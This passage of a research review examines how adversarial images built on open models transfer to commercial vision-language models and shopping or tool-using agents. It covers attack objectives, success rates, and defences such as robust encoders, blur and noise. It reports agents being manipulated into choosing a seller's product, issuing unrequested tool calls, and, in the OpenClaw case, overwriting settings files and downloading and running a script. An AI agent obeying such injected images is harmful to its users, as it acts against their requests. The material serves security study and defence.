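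A gain of that size can still leave the agent's choice unchanged, because the label of the seller's item has to become more likely than every other label on the page. Moving it from fourth place to second would not be enough. The average may also overstate how close the attack came to success, because part of the command, such as the word for clicking, is the same whichever item the agent picks.

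Every model in this test is open, including Mini-Gemini, which is a research model and not a version of Google's Gemini. The results are therefore not direct evidence about commercial agents.

Adversarial images don't always transfer even within a model family. Aichberger and colleagues' patch failed on a fourth Llama 3.2 model. Their task was harder than WebMirage's, though, because the model had to copy out a 33-token program exactly, while WebMirage's images only had to sway a choice between a few labelled items.

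Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, used open encoders to build images for an attack called CrossInject. They had an image generator draw a target scene that suggests the attacker's instruction. For an instruction to polish some writing, the target showed a person polishing their words. They tested the attack images on assistants built on two open VLMs, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision.

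The image was only one part of CrossInject. The attacker also planted the instruction in a document or web page that the assistant would read, and added text to the user's own message, which the kettle seller can't do. When the instruction was to judge the sentiment of a text, the full attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 72% without the perturbation. Random noise was no better than no perturbation. The image therefore affected models the team hadn't used to build it, but it strengthened an instruction the assistant had already received in writing. An older attack that relied on the image alone never succeeded.

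In most of CrossInject's tasks, the model only produced text. The exception was a test in which the team tried to make a small robot car, run by Qwen2-VL, drive straight past a stop sign. The car drove past the sign in 4 of 10 runs when it received only the harmful instruction, and in 9 of 10 under the full attack. Because the full attack changed both the sign and the wording of the command, the experiment doesn't show how much the image contributed. The team also gave the instruction as the user's own command, so they didn't test whether a third party could override the user.

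### Open captioners inside commercial agents

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents built on commercial models. They wrote 200 tasks for realistic test websites with classified adverts, a forum and a shop. The attacker could change each colour value in one picture by up to 16 steps, and the picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot. The team judged success by the final state of the website or the agent's reply. Each run started on the page with the altered picture, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page.

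The success rates of up to 67% in the paper's abstract come from attacks on a small open model, not from transferred images. Some agents use such a model, called a captioner, to describe each picture in words before the commercial model sees the page. An attacker who has the captioner's weights can alter a picture so that the captioner outputs an instruction instead of a description. In the tests, 92% of the altered pictures produced a caption with the attacker's text. GPT-4V or GPT-4o then read that caption as ordinary text, so the attack reached the commercial model as a text injection.

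To attack the commercial model itself, the team used four open CLIP models:

maximize over δ: Σᵢ [ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z) ) − cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻) ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model. The text z describes what the attacker wants the picture to show, such as "a white cellphone", and z⁻ describes what the attack moves the picture away from, such as "a black cellphone". The table compares the results of the two attacks.

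| What the image attacks | Commercial model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open captioner | GPT-4V | 67 |
| Open captioner | GPT-4o | 31 |
| GPT-4o, which captions each picture itself | GPT-4o | 19 |
| GPT-4o, which sees only the screenshot | GPT-4o | 10 |

Only the last two rows involve transfer to a commercial model. When GPT-4o captioned the pictures one at a time, 38% of its captions supported the attacker's goal, and the attack achieved that goal in half as many runs. Without captions, the altered picture was a small part of a large screenshot, and success fell to 10%.

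A simplified test helps explain that fall. The team showed a model four pictures on a blank page and asked it to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. The attack succeeded 55% of the time when the pictures were large and had no text beside them, but 13% of the time when they were small and text described the original picture. Shop pages usually show small photographs next to a product name and price, so the kettle seller would probably face conditions closer to the 13% case.

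The paper's examples of CLIP targets, including "a red chair" and "an empty table", are all things a picture can show, and none is a command. The agents that this attack misled were therefore probably still following their users' requests, but with a false idea of what an item looked like. The captioner attack could produce commands because its output was text.

Extra checks inside the agent can help or hurt. Some agents include an evaluator, a second model call that reviews the agent's work and can trigger another attempt. When the attack targeted an open captioner, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 31% to 25% if the evaluator received the true caption, but rose to 36% if it received the false one. Nearly all captioner attacks failed when GPT-4o captioned each picture separately and its captions overrode the captioner's. But this defense relies on GPT-4o's own captions, which the CLIP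 attack falsified 38% of the time.

### A seller's photograph among its competitors

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested almost exactly the kettle seller's situation. A shopping agent sees five products of the same type and must choose one. The attacker sells one of them and can alter only that product's photo, by at most 8 steps per colour value, without knowing where the photo will appear or which products will surround it.

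Their attack, PRAC, gives the model neither an instruction nor a false description. It raises the photograph's share of the model's attention:

maximize over δ: average of log( A(photograph) / A(page) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

A(photograph) is the attention from the words of the model's answer to the seller's photograph, and A(page) is the attention from those words to the whole screenshot. The average covers different positions, competing products and parts of the model. With access to the target model's weights, PRAC got the agent to choose the seller's product 83.7% of the time across four open models, compared with 20.7% for unaltered photographs. A filter for suspicious actions would probably miss the attack, since the user asked the agent to buy a product.

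PRAC also works on many models that developers have fine-tuned from the attacked one. On three such models, the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original. On a fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with one group of system prompts and from 80.8% to 35.0% with another. This supports the earlier suggestion that an assistant made by lightly retraining a public model would be vulnerable to attacks built on that model.

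The attack had almost no effect on the two commercial models tested, both of which are small and inexpensive. Seip and Hein built each image on three open models at once, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, and tested the images on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano. Both commercial models chose the seller's product at rates within a few percentage points of those for the unaltered photograph.

With the CLIP attack from Wu and colleagues, agents using the four open models chose the altered product 19.7% of the time, slightly less often than with no attack. When an instruction to choose the product was printed on its photograph, they chose it 35.5% of the time. The comparison didn't include M-Attack or its successors, which might still get an agent to choose a product by changing what the agent sees.

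### Tool calls on recent commercial models

Many agents act through tool calls, which are fixed-format commands to other software, such as a command to send an email. A single spelling error in the function name or arguments can make a call fail. *Repeat-After-Me*, whose visible injections spell out the reply the attacker wants, also tested whether optimized perturbations could make recent commercial models produce such calls.

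Four of the seven researchers list FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as an affiliation, and the others work at UC Berkeley. This 2026 test of optimized images therefore involved a major AI company, but it used other companies' models. It doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google find when they test their own agents.

Each of the 100 cases paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it. The system prompt told the model to use the tool only if the user's request required it. The attacker wanted the model to make a particular call unrelated to the question. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model made exactly that call.

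| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perturbation built on three open VLMs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoTTA | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Written instruction describing the goal | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Written text refined by querying the target | 47 | 47 | 85 |

The first two attacks failed completely even with no limit on how much they could change the picture, so a tight limit can't explain the failure. Outdated surrogates and low resolution aren't likely explanations either, because the second attack used recent open VLMs that accept high-resolution images. CoTTA's 10% on Gemini is the only sign of transfer, and Gemini may have been reading the faint words that CoTTA prints on the picture. In a second test, the attacker wanted the model to reveal private information from its system prompt, and no perturbation succeeded more than 1%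 of the time on these three models.

The last row shows that an image can make these models act, but the image contains words that anyone can read. The attacker refined those words by repeatedly querying the target, so this isn't a transfer result. The text does transfer to some extent, though. Injections refined on Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which the attacker had queried.

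Visible attacks on web agents can transfer even better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refined attack pages on Qwen3-VL-8B and then tested a selection of them on agents built on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Averaged over several defences, the pages compromised those agents 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The attacker controls what the whole page displays, which is far more control than a seller has by uploading one photograph.

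*Repeat-After-Me* also reports attacks that made an agent, OpenClaw, take actions. People can connect OpenClaw to a chat channel, where strangers can send it messages and pictures. In a simulation, an image with visible text, sent with a message, made GPT-5.5 overwrite one of the agent's settings files in 90% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all cases. Messages without an image succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then sent one of the images, with a message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which downloaded and ran a script.

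## Which differences between models block transfer?

Two VLMs can differ in their image encoder, their training, how they resize images, how they combine images with text, and whether they reason before answering. With open models, researchers can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. Commercial products differ in many ways at once, and their makers disclose little, so comparing two products can only suggest why an attack transfers to one and not the other.

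### The image encoder

A whole-model attack can fail to transfer even between models that share an encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on other models with the same encoder, including a nearly identical model whose projector had gone through an extra training stage. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) instead built four versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different encoders, then tested images made on each version against the other three.

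One encoder was ordinary CLIP. The other three had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

minimize over θ: average of [ max over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training picture and y for the correct answer. The inner step finds the perturbation that raises the loss L the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. FARE is a version of CLIP retrained this way, with a constraint that keeps its vectors close to the original's. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are larger encoders trained adversarially from the start, first on captioned pictures from the web and then on labelled photographs.

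The attacker tried only to spoil the captions, which is easier than forcing a particular one. The table gives CIDEr scores for attacks with a budget of 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, so lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Images built on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
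| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Images built on the CLIP version ruined that version's captions but barely affected those of the other three, even though all four versions started from the same language model. This controlled experiment shows that a different encoder can block a whole-model attack. It doesn't isolate the encoder perfectly, because each version also had its own projector and fine-tuned copy of the language model.

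Malik and colleagues' figures show high transfer among the CLIP-based encoders in only one direction, although they describe it as high in general. Images built on FARE cut the CLIP version's score by about 82 points, while images built on CLIP cut FARE's by about 4. A plausible reason is that FARE's training removed weaknesses that images built on CLIP can exploit. Images built on FARE have to exploit weaknesses that remained after the training, and CLIP has those too.

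The team also reports strong transfer between the two AdvXL encoders. But images built on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by 15 points and lowered the score of FARE, which is outside the family, by 21. In a second test, on questions about pictures, AdvXL-G lost 5.6 percentage points and FARE lost 4.1, so transfer was slightly stronger within the family.

A shared encoder isn't enough to make a whole-model attack transfer, and encoder attacks don't need one. Yuan and colleagues built FRA-Attack's images on three CLIP encoders and tested them on six open models whose encoders come from the CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP families. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 57% to 87% of pictures with five of the models and 28% with the sixth, Gemma 3. The attack on GPT-4o that used only DINOv2 encoders also suggests that the target and surrogate don't need to share an encoder.

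### What a robust encoder costs

Adversarial training blocks these images well, but the usual objection is that it makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. Malik and colleagues measured this effect on two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, one of which tests whether the model can read text in pictures. For the attacked scores in the table, the attacker had the model's weights and a budget of 8/255.

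| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked | Reading text: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

FARE and AdvXL-G lose much of their ordinary accuracy, especially at reading. AdvXL-G correctly answers only about half as many questions about text in images as CLIP does, which would be a serious drawback in an assistant that reads documents and web pages. AdvXLCLIP-L, whose developers skipped the final training on labelled photographs, loses much less. Its captioning score on clean images is only 4% below CLIP's, and it is the most robust of the four.

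The encoder has to be robust before adversarial training of the rest of the model can help. When the team adversarially trained a LLaVA model but left its ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged, the model's captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero.

These encoders also helped against attacks that force the model to output a sentence the attacker chose. The attacker, again with full access to the weights, tried to make LLaVA caption a photograph with an invitation to visit a web address, a request to reset a password or an insult. With ordinary CLIP, this worked nearly every time. FARE gave some protection at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attack at both budgets.

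There is less evidence about transferred encoder attacks. Malik and colleagues tried one, SSA-CWA, using several ordinary encoders as surrogates. Under this attack, the two AdvXLCLIP models named the main object correctly 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the nearest robust alternative. But SSA-CWA is weak by current standards, and the team didn't test M-Attack or its successors, so it is unclear how well a robust encoder would resist the best current methods.

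### Early fusion

Early-fusion models process image and text tokens in one network, so attack images might not transfer well between them and adapter models. The main evidence comes from Rando and colleagues, who built jailbreak images on the early-fusion model Chameleon-7B and tested them on Chameleon-30B and on LLaVA 1.6, an adapter model. Of 80 harmful requests, Chameleon-30B complied with none, with or without the attack. LLaVA complied with eight (10.0%) with the attack and seven (8.8%) without it.

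Half of these tests are weak evidence about transfer, because their images had already failed on Chameleon-7B once the real tokenizer was restored. The other images still worked on Chameleon-7B with that tokenizer for nearly half of the requests, so their failure on the other two models is stronger evidence.

Even so, early fusion is probably not the cause. Both Chameleon models use early fusion, yet the images failed to transfer from the smaller to the larger. The team describes a single tokenizer for the family, so both models should have received the same image tokens. Chameleon-30B was also an unusually hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack. Text suffixes built on Chameleon-7B did a little better than the images on Chameleon-30B, reaching at most 6.3%, but they reached 41.3% on LLaVA.

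To test whether the fusion method affects transfer, researchers could train two models on the same data, one with early fusion and one with an adapter, and try the same images on both. Rando and colleagues had no such pair, and Chameleon was the only open early-fusion family at the time. Their paper therefore shows only that jailbreak images made on one early-fusion model don't transfer to other models, much like images made on adapter models.

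However, the encoder attack M-Attack-V2 fooled both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nearly every picture. Rando and colleagues count both GPT-4o and Gemini as early-fusion models. If they are right, this result suggests that early fusion does little to stop a false description.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering might help a model detect that a picture looks odd. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running the same 1,000 image pairs on the standard and "thinking" versions of three commercial models. The table gives success rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

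| Attack | GPT-5.4: standard | GPT-5.4: thinking | Claude Opus 4.6: standard | Claude Opus 4.6: thinking | Gemini 3 Flash: standard | Gemini 3 Flash: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4 | 23.0 | 49.2 | 45.6 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3 | 27.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 30.9 | 34.7 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 47.5 | 45.4 |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5 | 46.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 50.8 | 51.0 |

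Thinking raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in five. No difference exceeds four percentage points, and the average difference is about zero. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because each model's versions with and without thinking presumably share their vision components, though the companies don't confirm this.

Yuan and colleagues give much the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that the reasoning starts from a misread picture. But the request was only "Describe this image", which gives a model little reason to doubt what it sees. A shopper's question about a kettle might expose a conflict between the photograph and the product title, and a thinking model could perhaps make better use of that conflict.

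OpenAI's o3 can return to the picture while it reasons, but this didn't protect it either. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3, at their looser threshold of 0.3. In one case, o3 zoomed in on a suspect region and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. Zooming may be a poor defence against this attack because M-Attack-V2 optimizes the picture on enlarged crops, which are the kind of view o3 gets when it zooms in.

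These tests all concern false descriptions, so the comparison between standard and thinking versions doesn't cover pictures that contain instructions. Reasoning could matter more for those, because a model that reads an instruction still has to decide whether to follow it.

### Resizing, tiling and other processing

A photograph rarely reaches an encoder exactly as the seller uploaded it. The shop may compress it, the agent may capture it as part of a screenshot, and the assistant may resize it again. Shrinking a picture replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages:

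new pixel = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ

The wᵢ are weights that add up to 1, and the last term is what remains of the perturbation. Suppose the software halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels into one. If the attacker raised all four by 16, the new pixel is also 16 too high. If the attacker raised two by 16 and lowered the other two by 16, the changes cancel. If each pixel was raised or lowered by 16 at random, the typical change falls to 16/√4, or 8. Shrinking therefore weakens or removes fine noise but keeps broad shapes.

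Some VLMs also cut large pictures into tiles and encode each tile separately. An adversarial image optimized as a whole could then lose its effect, because no tile contains all of it and the patch boundaries fall in new places. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients for overlapping crops and found that encoders are sensitive to such shifts. But a method that makes every region carry part of the target should work better on tiled images than one that optimizes only the whole picture.

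That is still conjecture, because none of these studies compares the same model with and without tiling. The closest to a controlled test of resizing is Zhu's experiment on LLaVA-Next-72B, where the best success rate for transferred perturbations fell by more than half when they passed through the model's own resizing step.

Yuan and colleagues processed finished FRA-Attack images in three ways before sending them to commercial models. The table gives success rates at a threshold of 0.5, each based on 100 pictures.

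| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 43 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 48 | 55 |
| Trimmed edges, then enlarged | 83 | 59 | 63 |
| Light blur | 29 | 3 | 22 |

Compression made no clear difference. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest didn't protect the models, and the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 rose by 16 points. The attack uses random crops during optimization, which probably explains why it survives cropping. A slight blur was a far more effective defense. A service that smooths pictures before encoding them could therefore block many of these images unintentionally, and small differences in processing could explain part of the variation between products. The companies don't publish enough detail to check this.

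Adding random noise to attacked pictures can also help. When Malik and colleagues did this before passing the pictures to an ordinary LLaVA model, the pictures' vectors moved back towards those of the clean originals, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71. Performance recovered from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models. Noise still helped when the attacker optimized for noisy pictures, but the team warns that it would not stop an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. These attacks were built on LLaVA's own weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well noise works against transferred images.

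### Training, and the puzzle of Claude

Earlier Claude models resisted several attacks that worked well on GPT models, including M-Attack and CoTTA. Anthropic's training may not explain this, because the resistance to false descriptions didn't last: Claude Opus 4.6 was the most vulnerable of the six standard commercial models in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

Patch size is the best clue to the earlier results, since the images that fooled Claude 3.7 were mainly built on encoders with 32-pixel patches. Zhao and colleagues measured transfer between single encoders. Images built on CLIP-B/32 scored 0.55 on CLIP-B/16, which has smaller patches, but transfer in the other direction scored only 0.37. The two encoders are otherwise very similar, so perturbations seem to transfer more easily from coarse patches to fine ones than the reverse. If Claude 3.7 processes images coarsely, that would explain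 why images built on fine patches mostly failed against it.

Shrinking the picture can also make a model's vision coarse. A 224 by 224 pixel picture contains 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. If it is shrunk to 112 by 112, it contains 49 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each covering the same part of the scene as before. Someone who sees only the model's answers would have trouble telling whether the encoder uses large patches or the picture was shrunk.

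The pattern had disappeared by Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues built FRA-Attack images using only CLIP-B/16, and the attack succeeded on 23% of pictures with Claude, 14% with Gemini 3 Flash and 6% with GPT-5.4.

Adversarial training could also explain why some models resist transfer. Malik and colleagues found that images built on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on robust encoders. M-Attack-V2 uses only ordinary CLIP encoders and still fools Claude Sonnet 5.5 on nearly every picture, so adversarial training probably hasn't made that model's encoder strongly robust. The comparison is loose, because Malik and colleagues' images used half the budget and a different kind of attack. It also doesn't rule out adversarial training in Claude 3.5 or in the GPT-6 models, which resist M-Attack-V2 better than GPT-4o did.

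Training a model to distrust instructions in pictures could help explain the CoTTA result, but not the low captioning rates, because a model that describes the wrong scene is still doing what its user asked. Yuan and colleagues note that the visual architectures of these commercial systems aren't public. Outsiders can't say why Claude 3.5 resisted without knowing what encoder it used and how Anthropic trained it.

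### What private weights protect

An attacker can't run a whole-model attack on a target whose weights are private. This matters most when the attacker needs exact words. Malik and colleagues could make an ordinary LLaVA model write a chosen sentence almost every time because they had its weights. Perturbations built on other models, by contrast, have almost never made a commercial model issue an exact tool call.

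Keeping weights private does much less to prevent false descriptions. Yuan and colleagues used none of their targets' weights, even when those were public. FRA-Attack's success rate averaged 67% on the six open models and 60% on the six standard commercial ones, so the commercial models were only slightly harder to fool. The attacker didn't need the targets' weights because they already had encoders that respond to pictures similarly enough to the targets.

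Keeping a model's weights secret protects it better if the company also changes the encoder. FARE shows roughly what would happen if a company adversarially trained the public CLIP encoder and kept the result secret. Images built on the original CLIP lowered the FARE model's captioning score by 4 points, while images built on its own weights lowered it by 99. Secrecy would help this much only because the training made the encoder different from the public one. An attacker could also look for a better surrogate, and images built on AdvXL-H, another robust encoder, lowered FARE's score by 21 points.

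Adding a second encoder may not help if the first is still public. Malik and colleagues built a LLaVA model that used both CLIP and AdvXL-G, a more robust encoder. Under attack at 8/255, its captioning score was 10.9, compared with 8.4 for CLIP alone and 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone. The robust encoder did almost nothing to make up for CLIP's weakness, and a company that combines a public encoder with a private one could have the same problem. However, the attacker had the weights of both encoders in this test, so it doesn't show exactly what would happen if one were secret.
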